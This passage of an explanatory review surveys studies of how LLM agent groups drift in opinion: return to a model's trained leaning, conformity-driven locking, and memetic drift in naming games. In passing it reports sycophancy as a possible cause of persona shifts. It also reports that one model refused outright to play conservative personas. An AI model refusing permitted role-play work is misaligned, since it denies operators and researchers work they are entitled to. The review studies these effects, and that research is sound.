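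The agents may have moved toward the model's leaning only because talking makes agents milder and that leaning happened to be mild. To test this, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model's leaning and kept the personas the same. They asked a Republican agent 100 neutrally worded political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. Fine-tuning is further training that alters a model's weights. When they repeated the debates with the original personas, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

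The change was larger when the training could alter more of the model. At the end of the debate on racism, the rating of the agent with no party was 8.4 with the original model, 5.1 after the lightest fine-tuning and 1.9 after the heaviest. It fell to 0.4 when the researchers also trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones.

This is good evidence that the weights affect what an agent says even when its persona stays the same, but weaker evidence about the effect of conversation. A model trained on Republican answers may make a Democratic character sound more Republican before the conversation starts, which could partly explain a shift of all the ratings together.

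### Groups that began with the same false belief

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. Ten GPT-3.5 agents with varied personas started with opinions spread evenly from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They then took part in 100 exchanges, and in each one an agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. Across 15 topics, the average opinion ended at -1.33 when the statement was false and at +0.52 when it was true. Agents that the researchers questioned repeatedly without discussion drifted in a similar direction.

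In two further runs, all ten agents began as convinced deniers of global warming, forming a like-minded cluster. When the statement was that warming is a hoax, they started at +2 and ended at about -1.3, largely abandoning their belief. When the statement was that warming is real, they started at -2 and ended at -1.2, keeping most of their denial. Only the wording differed between the runs, so the model's leaning here was partly a response to the kind of statement it was given, and not just a view about the climate. Chuang and colleagues suspect that models are trained more to refute false statements than to endorse true ones.

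Chuang and colleagues could prevent the agents from converging by instructing them to have confirmation bias. The strong version told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss the rest. This raised the final spread of opinions, measured as a standard deviation, from 0.60 to 1.24 for false statements and from 0.66 to 1.52 for true ones. The spread at the start was 1.49, so the instruction seems to have kept agents roughly as far apart as they already were rather than polarising them.

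### Pairs that began in full agreement

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) studies conversations between like-minded agents. The researchers gave two agents the same strong stance, liberal or conservative, on one of eight American political topics, including abortion, gun control, healthcare and marijuana. Each prompt contained the stance, a longer description of it and an example of how someone holding it might talk. The two agents then exchanged 20 messages. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of topic, stance and model, using nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

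Another model classified the stance of every message on a five-point scale. Its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' labels for 1,000 messages. The researchers counted a shift when an agent set up as strongly conservative wrote a message that supported the liberal position, or the reverse.

Such shifts were common, even though both agents held the same view and neither had any reason to argue against it. They went mostly from conservative to liberal. Of the conversations about climate change between two conservative agents running on Mixtral, an open model, 92% contained at least one shift to the liberal side. The figures were 96% for groups of five agents and 86% for groups of ten, so larger like-minded groups did not prevent shifts. For most models, shifts appeared after only a few messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an extreme case, as it refused to play conservative characters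 at all.

Liberal agents shifted to the conservative side much less often, though how much less depends on the classifier. The original classifier found no such shifts in the Mixtral conversations about climate change. When Coppolillo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the same conversations, it found shifts to the conservative side in 30%. It also found shifts to the liberal side in 93% of the conservative conversations, so the asymmetry is still large.

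The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. The longest conversation filled at most 64% of any model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the agents had not lost their instructions. Removing the agents' names made no difference, and neither did telling them they were very protective of their views.

#### Whether the second agent follows the first

Language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever they are told, so an agent might change sides because its partner has. For each model and topic, Coppolillo and colleagues estimated the chance that the second agent shifts once the first has done so. They conclude that sycophancy may contribute to the shifts but cannot be their root cause. In several combinations of model and topic, only one of the two agents shifted on average, and the first agent to shift did so when its partner had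 not yet changed sides.

Even if an agent were likely to shift after its partner did, that would not prove that the partner influenced it. Both agents run on the same model with the same persona, so whatever moved the first is likely to move the second too. To isolate the partner's effect, one would have to compare agents at the same point in a conversation, some whose partner has shifted and some whose partner has not.

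The procedure also makes shifts last longer than they otherwise might. Whenever the classifier detected a new opinion, the program rewrote that agent's prompt to match it. The agent's first shift came before any rewrite, but from then on its instructions supported the new position. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent that shifted once would have returned to its original persona.

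#### Why questionnaires missed the shifts

Coppolillo and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, which is the usual way to test models for bias. They gave each agent its persona and asked it ten times how strongly it agreed with a typical statement from its own side. Most models answered in character, and only GPT-3.5 and Gemma 1.1, a small open model, leaned noticeably liberal.

One likely reason is that the questionnaire is too easy, because a prompt that states an agent's position already contains the answer to questions about it. In a conversation, the agent has to keep producing new reasons and examples, so the model's training can influence more of what the agent says. Each message also stays in the text both agents read next, so a concession in one message can lead to a larger one later.

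The two scores are also calculated differently. The questionnaire score is an average over ten answers, while the conversation score uses the largest deviation in each conversation. An agent that gave the opposite answer once in ten would score 0.4 out of 4 on the questionnaire, but one such message in a conversation would give it a score of 4. Some of the gap between the tests therefore comes from the scoring, and a fair comparison would apply the same measure to both. The scoring doesn't explain the shifts themselves, which appeared in nearly every conversation in the Mixtral example.

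The experiment is also limited in what it can show about polarisation. Coppolillo and colleagues assume that like-minded agents do not influence one another when they hear no conflicting information, but psychologists have found the opposite in people. Their agents also started at the strongest position on the scale, which left them room to retreat but not to become more extreme.

### Separating the partner's influence from the model's

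Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, measured how much each influence contributes. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements, from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi, over five rounds. The researchers used six models and every combination of starting opinions from -2 to +2. They then fitted an equation to the changes in opinion. Its two main parts are:

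change in opinion = α × (partner's opinion - own opinion) + β × (model's leaning - own opinion)

Here α is the strength of the partner's influence and β is the strength of the pull towards the model's leaning. Both weaken as the conversation continues. The full equation also has terms for a tendency to agree with any statement and for the influence of the first speaker's opening position.

With made-up values of 0.3 for α and 0.2 for β, and a model that leans towards -1, an agent at +2 that talks to one at 0 changes by 0.3 × (-2) + 0.2 × (-3), or -1.2. If its partner agrees with it and is also at +2, the first term is zero, but the agent still changes by -0.6 because of the model's leaning.

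In all six models, the pull towards the model's leaning explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor. Opinions usually settled after one round, and agents that started further from the leaning moved more. The leanings that Brockers and colleagues inferred from the conversations broadly matched the answers the models gave without a persona. These leanings were near one end of the scale on questions with a scientific consensus, and closer to the middle on matters of taste.

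The opinions of the two most capable models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, moved the least, and the partner's influence on them tended to be larger than the pull of their own leanings. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025, preprint) caution that this partly reflects weak biases in these models rather than strong influence from the partner. They also cannot say whether greater capability was the reason. Still, a persona may hold better in newer models than in GPT-3.5, which supplied much of the early evidence and is now several generations old.

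The equation has no term for like-minded agents pushing each other toward more extreme positions. If two agents at +1 encouraged each other to move to +2, the change would show up in the fit as the model's leaning or as noise. But a strong effect of this kind is unlikely in this setting, because the conversations on each topic mostly ended near a single point, whichever side the agents started on.

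### Agents that accept some positions more readily than others

A group can also drift because its members move more easily in one direction. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found that agents were more likely to accept a view the more it agreed with the statement under discussion. The agents did not accept everything their peers argued, and they did not listen only to peers whose views were close to their own.

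An earlier version of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The 140 agents debated the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. The researchers chose it because it has no correct answer for a model to return to. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each debate, one agent argued for its view, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, changing its own opinion by at most one point.

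Some populations discussed the statement that the ship is the same, and others the statement that it is different. Populations that started with evenly spread opinions came to agree with whichever statement they were given, and so did populations divided between the two extremes. If the model had a settled view about the ship, agents should have agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other. But in a later manuscript by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, which averages ten runs of each setting, Llama 3 agents given the statement that the ship is different mostly ended up mildly disagreeing with it.

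A model's apparent opinion may therefore be a habit of saying yes. Brockers and colleagues also found this habit, but it varied by model. It was strong in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and reversed in Qwen. Researchers can detect it by asking about each statement and its negation, as both groups did.

In another run, all 140 agents started by disagreeing with the statement, about 100 of them strongly. Those running on Mistral mostly came to agree. Since no agent agreed at the start, the first to switch presumably did so by rejecting a peer's more negative argument, which moves an agent a step away from that peer. Llama 3 agents continued to disagree. They became less extreme when the statement was that the ship is the same, but the share who strongly disagreed grew when the statement was that it is different. This growth in strong disagreement is group polarisation by definition,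 and a general tendency to agree cannot explain it.

The method is less useful for studying perfect agreement. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, the follow-up by Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), explains that two agents with identical opinions keep them whatever they say to each other. A cluster in which everyone agrees exactly cannot move under this rule, so its stability is not evidence about the model.

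### Losing a persona and returning to trained values

When an agent assigned a conservative persona starts to argue for liberal positions, it has drifted from that persona. Whether it has also drifted from its operator's intended values depends on whether the operator put those values in the persona or elsewhere.

Suppose a museum runs an agent that plays a medieval astronomer who believes the sun circles the earth. After long conversations with other historical characters, the agent begins to correct visitors with modern astronomy. The museum has lost the character it wanted, even though what the agent now says is true. Now suppose a shop gives an agent the persona of an eager salesman but relies on the model's training to keep it honest. If the agent drops the sales talk and admits that a product won't suit a customer, it has also lost its persona, but it has kept the honesty the shop cared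 about. Such a shop might even welcome a strong pull towards the model's own leanings, because it would limit how far a group of salesman agents could talk one another into lying.

However, developers did not necessarily mean to instil every leaning. A model that refutes false claims about the climate may well be doing what its developers trained it to do, but it is much less likely that anyone intended a model to agree with both answers to the Ship of Theseus. It is harder to tell whether political leanings were intended. Coppolillo and colleagues could not trace the origin of the liberal shift because all nine of their models had been trained on human feedback. The direction is also not always liberal, since a study of 10,000 agent communities found rightward shifts. The fine-tuned Mistral agents were also returning to trained leanings, which Taubenfeld and colleagues had instilled in under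 ten minutes.

Researchers need to know what a model answers without any persona to show that an agent has returned to the model's leaning, rather than merely lost its persona. Taubenfeld et al. and Brockers et al. measured this. Coppolillo et al. questioned only agents with personas, and relied on other research to claim that many models lean liberal. Their experiment is strong evidence that agents lose their personas among like-minded agents, but only indirect evidence that the model's leaning replaces them.

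### Clusters that already share the model's leaning

A return to the model's leaning is hardest to tell from group polarisation when a cluster already leans the same way. Suppose a model leans towards +1 on a scale from -3 to +3. The two views then make these predictions:

| Cluster's average at the start | If agents return to the model's leaning | If agents push one another outward |
|---|---|---|
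| -2 | Rises towards +1 and changes sides | Falls towards -3 |
| +0.5 | Rises to about +1 and stops | Rises, possibly well past +1 |
| +1 | Stays where it is | Rises |
| +2 | Falls towards +1 | Rises towards +3 |

The cluster at +2 is the most informative, because it is on the model's side but more extreme than the model. Taubenfeld and colleagues' Democratic agents were in roughly this position on three of the four topics. When they talked to one another, their ratings moved back towards the party-less agent's rating, as the return view predicts. The comparison is imperfect because agents that start close to 10 on a ten-point scale have little room to go higher.

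A language model's own leaning can also pull a group beyond the range of its members' starting positions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of opinion change, each person mixes other people's opinions with their own initial one, so the group's opinions always stay within their starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this held only for some families of language models. In others, agents were drawn towards an anchor that differed from their initial opinion, and their support for the correct answer moved outside the starting range. Someone who saw only the group's opinions might conclude that its members had radicalised one another.

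If the agents drift because they push one another toward more extreme views, an operator might reduce the drift by mixing them with opponents. If the cause is the model's own leaning, opponents that run on the same model will tend to drift toward the same views, and the operator would need a different model or a firmer persona.

The return view does not easily explain some echo chamber simulations, especially Ohagi's, in which GPT-4 agents united for or against AI rights depending on their initial mix of opinions. The prompts may account for part of the difference between studies, since Ohagi's agents were given their current stance and reason again at every turn, while Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents had a fixed background story and a growing conversation. But Ohagi's result changed when only the initial mix changed, so the other agents' opinions must have mattered too.

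## The view that the visible majority decides

An agent may side with the majority of the agents it can see. On this view, the number of peers who hold an opinion matters more than their arguments for it. A like-minded cluster keeps its position because each member sees that the others agree, and the cluster returns to the model's own leaning only if that leaning is strong enough to overcome the majority.

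On this view, dividing a population has an effect even if the agents' arguments and instructions stay the same, because it changes which majority each agent sees. Researchers have expressed the idea in a formula that predicts when a group will resist its model's leaning and when it will give in.

### Fifty agents that see one another's choices

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no personas and no memory, and the prompt did not tell them to follow anyone. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs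 of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, but six were everyday preferences such as pizza or pasta.

They described each group by a number m, the majority's lead. This is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An evenly split group has m = 0, and a unanimous one has m = +1 or -1. If 5 agents support the first opinion and 45 the second, m is -0.8.

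One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, consistently came to support gender self-identification when they started evenly split. When they started at m = -0.4, with 15 agents for gender self-identification and 35 against, some runs ended on each side. When they started at m = -0.8, almost every run ended with the group supporting biological sex classification.

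The starting point did not always matter. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up supporting renewable energy wherever they began. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, moved towards gender self-identification from every starting point.

### The conformity formula

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the majority it sees. One formula fitted almost all the models and opinion pairs:

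P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion when the lead is m. The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, turns any number into a value between -1 and +1, so P(m) lies between 0 and 1. The graph of P(m) is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it sides with the majority. (Brockers and colleagues used the same letter for something else, the pull of the model's leaning.)

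The number h measures the model's leaning in the same units as the lead. With h = 0.1, an agent behaves as if the first opinion's lead were 0.1 greater than it is. A 55 to 45 majority for the other opinion would exactly cancel that leaning and leave the agent undecided. De Marzo and colleagues inferred h from choices agents made when shown a list of peers, so it may differ from the leaning the model shows when it sees no peers.

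Physicists use this formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field favours one direction. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) presents a basic version of the magnet model as a very simple account of opinion, in which agents are influenced by the majority of those they interact with. The approach is also linked to early research on group polarisation. According to *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of the physicist Galam's models, he and Moscovici used a related model to explain why human groups so often settle on an extreme decision instead of an average one.

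### When a group can stay locked against its leaning

A group stops changing when its members' choices reproduce the lead they see. An agent that picks the first opinion with probability P adds 2P - 1 to the lead on average, and by the formula 2P - 1 equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group therefore rests where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose h is positive, so the model leans towards the first opinion. There is always a resting point with a positive m, where the group follows that leaning. If there is also a stable resting point with a negative m, the group can keep favouring the second opinion despite that leaning.

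Plotting both sides of the equation against m shows when that happens. The left side is a straight diagonal, the right side is the S-shaped curve, and the group rests where they cross. Increasing h shifts the curve left. At some value of h, the lower part of the curve only just touches the diagonal, and beyond that value the two no longer cross at a negative m.

Where the two lines touch, they have the same slope. The diagonal has a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of β(1 - m²), because the slope of tanh is 1 - tanh² and tanh equals m at this point. Setting β(1 - m²) = 1 gives m = -√(1 - 1/β). Putting this value into the resting condition and solving for h gives the limit:

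limit on h = √(1 - 1/β) - (1/β) × artanh √(1 - 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can stay locked against its leaning only if h is smaller than this limit. If β is 1 or less, the curve is nowhere steeper than the diagonal and no group can lock. Above 1, the limit rises with conformity:

| Conformity β | Largest leaning a locked group can resist |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
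| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.54 |

The calculation strictly holds only for very large groups. In a group of 50, a run of chance choices could eventually release the group, though this may take a very long time.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit. De Marzo and colleagues report about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. They used small versions of both, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off and GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to its minimum.

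The researchers also tested the limit directly. For each model, they ran 10 simulations on each of 20 random opinion pairs, starting with a lead of 0.9 against the model's leaning. The limit separated the pairs where groups stayed locked from the pairs where they returned. This test is more convincing than the formula's good fit because it used single agents' choices to predict what whole groups would do.

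### Two clusters, mixed and apart

Every agent in De Marzo and colleagues' study saw all the others, so the study did not cover clusters. The illustration below applies their formula to two clusters of equal size, using made-up values. Conformity is β = 2, so the limit is about 0.27, and the model leans slightly towards view A (h = 0.1). In the first cluster, 95% of the agents support view B (m = -0.9), and in the second, 95% support A (m = +0.9). The last column repeats the calculation with a stronger leaning of h = 0.4.

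| Whom an agent sees | Lead of A | Chance of picking A if h = 0.1 | Chance of picking A if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters, mixed together | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Only the first cluster | -0.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Only the second cluster | +0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the weaker leaning, if the clusters are mixed, each agent sees an even split and picks A with a probability of 0.60. A gains a lead, which attracts more agents until almost the whole population supports A. If the clusters stay apart, an agent in the first one picks A with a probability of only 0.04. About 5% of that cluster supported A at the start, so its support for A barely changes.

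Separation determines the outcome here, although no agent hears a new argument or adopts a more extreme view. The leaning toward A is the same in both arrangements but has much less effect inside the cluster. It raises the chance of picking A from 50% to 60% in an evenly split population, but by only about one percentage point in the first cluster, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat when the majority is large.

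With the stronger leaning of 0.4, which is above the limit, the first cluster returns to A by itself. An agent there picks A with probability 0.12, so support for A grows and the next agents see a smaller majority against it. If all the agents chose at the same time, A's lead would go from -0.9 to -0.76, -0.62, -0.41, -0.02 and then +0.64. Keeping the clusters apart would only delay the change.

Under Brockers and colleagues' equation, a cluster could not lock in this way, because agents that agree have no influence on each other. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, agreement holds the group in place. The difference is partly due to what the agents could see. Brockers and colleagues' agents could each compare their own position with their partner's, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only the list.

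The formula can fit some results that seemed to conflict. A weak leaning would explain why Ohagi's GPT-4 agents united on different sides depending on their starting mix, and a leaning above the limit would explain why Chuang and colleagues' climate deniers largely gave up the claim that warming is a hoax. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, β and h, so it could have matched the opposite results just as well. Testing it on those experiments would require measuring both numbers first.

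### What De Marzo and colleagues' agents did not have

The agents saw which opinion each peer supported, but not the reasons. A model that sides with 45 peers when it sees only their opinions might resist them if their arguments were poor, or be persuaded by five peers with good ones. The agents also did not see their own previous choice, so they had no earlier position to defend. This probably makes conformity look stronger than it would be among agents with personas or a memory.

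De Marzo and colleagues imposed the opposing majority themselves. Their experiment shows that a group can keep a majority view that goes against its leaning, but gives little reason to expect an evenly mixed group to reach that majority unaided. In a real deployment, the majority might come from the personas an operator assigns or from agents choosing whom to follow. A few agents that never change their view can also shift some groups to it, and those groups keep that view after the agents leave.

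De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" in their paper's title only for a group that supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group that leans towards pizza and gets locked into pasta counts as misaligned, and so would a group of climate sceptics that got locked into accepting climate science. The locked opinion need not be harmful or conflict with what an operator wants. Conformity could even help an operator who wants agents to hold a position that the model does not favour, because agents that see one another holding it would be less likely to return to the model's leaning.

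The agents' behaviour did not depend much on the details of the set-up. The S-shaped curve appeared with five wordings of the prompt, at three temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5, and in groups of 20 to 500. The wording changed β and h somewhat, so a pair of opinions could be below the limit with one prompt and above it with another. In larger groups, conformity was about the same or slightly stronger, and the leaning tended to be weaker, so large groups may lock more easily.

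In each of three model families, the larger model tended to conform more than the smaller one, although the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve. Their evidence comes from models that answered with little or no reasoning, and it may not apply to models that think at length before answering.

A locked group also complicates the idea of a lasting change. Its agents have no memory, so the group's position persists only through the visible list of opinions. If a researcher questioned one agent privately, without the list, its answer would show no trace of that position, even though the group keeps acting on the majority that all its members can see.

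### Communities that exchange reasons

In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), the agents had more information to draw on. The researchers ran about 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents, on four small models. Some communities discussed political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and each agent had the persona of a different person. Others worked on competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, and each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its expertise.

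The discussion lasted eight rounds. In each round, every agent chose a side and sent its contacts a two-sentence message stating its position and one reason. The program labelled each link as friendly or unfriendly and accordingly told the receiving agent that it tended to agree or disagree with the sender. In most communities, El and colleagues assigned these labels at random, so friendly contacts were not especially similar to one another. Direct tests of homophily therefore need a different design.

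The researchers sampled each agent's vote five times per round and used the average as its opinion. They call a community's conviction high if most of its agents repeat their own answer nearly every time. Conviction rose with every model and on both kinds of question. Communities that were undecided at first tended to move towards agreement or towards two firm camps, and the share in agreement grew steadily. However, conviction measures only how consistently an agent votes, so an agent that mildly agrees with a statement five times out of five has as much conviction as one that agrees passionately. The rise in conviction therefore does not show that the agents' views became more extreme.

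#### Whether local majorities predict choices

El and colleagues fitted a formula with the same S-shaped curve, in which an agent's next vote depends on its own predisposition and its contacts' current votes. They compared it with simpler versions on questions they had not used for fitting. The table gives the scores for predicting one round ahead on political statements, with the same communication networks that were used for fitting. Always predicting "no change" would score 50%.

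| What the prediction uses | Range of scores across the four models |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's predisposition | 48% to 61% |
| Predisposition and the average opinion of the whole community | 55% to 68% |
| Predisposition and the votes of the agent's own contacts | 75% to 86% |

An agent's own contacts predicted its vote much better than the community's average did, which is good support for the view that the majority that matters is the one an agent can see. Part of the advantage comes from the labels on the links, which the community-average version ignores. The comparison also favours peers over a model's own leanings, because El and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a model's answers varied between attempts. Peers would have had little to change if a model had given the same answer every time.

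The formula also worked for newer models. In communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored about 82% on political statements and 80% on mathematics.

Friendly contacts had more influence than unfriendly ones in all four models. In most cases, agents moved slightly towards the position of a contact even when they had been told that they tended to disagree with that contact. This kind of opposition was usually too weak to keep two groups in disagreement, which helps explain why so many communities ended in agreement.

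#### Majorities that lost

The initial majority did not always win. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, it dissolved or gave way to the other side in up to 11% or 12% of communities. On mathematics problems, communities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. In the fitted formula, contacts who held the right answer had more influence than those who held the wrong one, which may explain this. Either their reasons were better or the model found the right answer easier to accept, so the number of contacts on each side was not the only influence.

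On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma-3n-E4B, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5-9B, and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama 3.1 8B it stayed near 53%. El and colleagues balanced the statements so that a tendency to agree with statements could not produce this drift.

The result for GPT-4o-mini does not fit the majority view well, because most of its communities began on the left and conformity alone should have moved them further left. The result does not clearly support the return view either. All these agents had personas, so their first answers may not show where the model leans without one.

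### Group size and chance

Researchers use naming games to study how a majority forms in a group that starts without one. In these games, agents repeatedly meet in pairs and try to settle on a common word. Each agent sees only its own recent encounters, so it responds to the majority among the encounters it remembers.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose between two words, such as "straight" and "gay". Each agent gained 100 points if the pair picked the same word and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five encounters. The researchers extracted the probability of each word for every possible memory from four models, which let them simulate very large populations with little computation. They compared the word an agent preferred before any encounter with the one its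 population settled on.

Interaction changed the preference in three ways. Some populations amplified a preference their members already had. Others settled mostly on one word although their members started out neutral, and some chose the word their members had initially disfavoured. Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" at first, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations on two models settled on one word and populations on the other two settled on the opposite word, even though individual agents on all four had nearly the same initial preference.

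Reversals make it hard to predict a group's behavior from its model's own leaning. Flint and colleagues' agents adjusted their choices to what they remembered, and a model may respond more readily to a memory full of one word than to one full of the other. Questioning an agent alone cannot reveal that difference.

The outcome was more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents started neutral between "White" and "African". Populations of 3 settled on "African" in about 60% of runs, populations of 10 in 72%, populations of 100 in 98%, and populations of 1,000 in practically all. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tests with a few agents could therefore produce either outcome even when a large deployment would always produce the same one.

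Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual preferences and the collective outcome, and say that it does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Their agents all ran on the same model, could interact with any other agent in the population, and chose between words without giving reasons. In a variant where agents also gave short justifications, outcomes were again more predictable in larger groups.

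#### Agreement by luck

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how a neutral group can reach agreement. Each agent holds probabilities for the possible words but can only say a word drawn from them. The listener treats that word as evidence and becomes more likely to use it. An early chance choice can therefore spread through the group, much as a gene can become universal in a small population without being useful. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, which is unrelated to value drift as defined here.

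If one of two words has a slight advantage, luck competes with it. For a bias of size b in what speakers say, N agents, and a listener that moves a fraction a of the way towards each word it hears, Tanaka derives approximately:

chance that the favoured word wins = 1 / (1 + e^(-bN/a))

If b is 0.01 and a is 0.2, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time with 8 agents, 98% with 80, and practically always with 800. Experiments with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Groups of 8 choosing between the names "Dog" and "Cat" varied a good deal from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

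Agreement among a few agents is therefore weak evidence that they found good reasons, or even that their model leans that way. The later conference version, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applies the theory to "near-tie" choices, where several options are defensible, and includes a test in which agents choose among municipal budget plans. Several small clusters given such a question might disagree only because of chance differences at the start. An operator could run each cluster several times to see whether the disagreement is stable.

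### Randomness and mixed models

A slight bias can quickly determine a group's decision when agents give little weight to anything but the majority. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents build stock portfolios, see one another's answers and revise their own over seven rounds. At low temperatures, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, the agents agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios dominated by American companies. The group was less prone to this at higher temperatures. In a second task, six GPT-3.5 agents judged pairs of chatbot answers, and at low temperatures their consensus favoured answers by GPT-3.5. Performance in both tasks was also worse at low temperatures.

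Okawa's theory, which is similar to De Marzo and colleagues' formula, predicts that a biased consensus forms once λρN/T exceeds roughly 1. Here λ is each agent's conformity, ρ is the share of the other agents it can see, N is the number of agents and T is the temperature. Showing each agent fewer peers should therefore weaken the consensus, and it did in a simple task where agents chose between the letters O and I.

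The two studies differ on how much group size and temperature matter. In Okawa's theory, peers' influence adds up, so doubling their number doubles the pressure. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity rose only slightly, if at all, between groups of 20 and 500, which suggests that agents respond mainly to the proportion of peers on each side. Okawa's theory concerns debates with around 3 to 10 agents, where each additional peer may matter more. De Marzo and colleagues also saw little effect of temperature, but they tested only up to 0.5, while Okawa tested up to 1.5.

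Models also differ in how much they conform. Okawa estimated λ from a task on gender stereotypes, in which agents assigned jobs to a woman's or a man's name. DeepSeek had the highest value, while the GPT-4.1 models had negative values, which would mean they tended to move away from the majority. The visible majority may therefore decide the outcome for some models and tasks and have little influence on others.

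Mixing models weakened the consensus. Okawa compared groups of three agents running the same model with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. On a scale from -1 to +1, the final lead ranged from -0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from -0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups. Mixing agents with different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance in the portfolio and judging tasks.

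Models in a mixed group do not necessarily have equal influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with models from seven families in which the population settled on the stronger model's word. The paper's explanation is that models repeat the majority word in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. This gives the other models more consistent evidence, so the larger model's word gradually becomes the majority in their memories too. Adding a different model to a cluster could therefore replace one leaning with another.

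### Peers who count for more or less than one vote

Agents' responses to their peers depend on much besides the number of peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which agents conformed more when a question was difficult or they were uncertain. Step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to accept a consensus, whether it was wrong or correct. On visual tasks, even a small share of peers with the correct answer reduced conformity, and an equal split almost eliminated it. On multiple-choice questions, however, a single correct ally made most models conform more.

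Trust also matters in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), where agents discuss many issues and track how much they trust each other. The researchers argue that a single yes-or-no variable per agent, as in El and colleagues' formula, cannot represent agents that agree on some issues and disagree on others. In their theory, an agent moves towards a speaker it trusts and away from one it distrusts, and it comes to trust those who agree with it.

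Caticha and colleagues compared these rules with the behaviour of a language model. They gave the model fictional records favouring one of two invented entities, then the conclusion of an analyst with a good or bad record of accuracy. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in about 95% of 550 measurements. By contrast, El and colleagues' agents mostly moved slightly towards contacts they had been told they tended to disagree with. The results are compatible because a source with a record of being wrong gives an agent reason to believe the opposite, but a source that tends to disagree with the agent may still be right.

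If trust does grow with agreement, a population could divide without an operator separating anyone. In Caticha and colleagues' simulations, agents that started from random opinions could form two camps, each trusting its own members and distrusting the other. These agents followed equations rather than calling a language model, so the simulations show what the rules would lead to if agents kept following them. If agents responded only to how many others held each opinion, they would have no reason to divide this way when all of them could see the same population.

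## Whether discussion moves a like-minded group outward

Suppose four agents are neutral or in favour of a proposal, and their ratings average +1.5 on a scale from -3 to +3. If like-minded agents push one another towards the extreme, discussion should raise the average. If agents return to the model's own leaning, the average should move towards that leaning, whether it is higher or lower. If agents mainly adjust to the peers they can see, their ratings should converge near the middle of the group, and the average should barely change. Liu and colleagues tested which of these happens in September 2026 by repeating Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment with agents in place of students.

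### The 1969 experiment with agents

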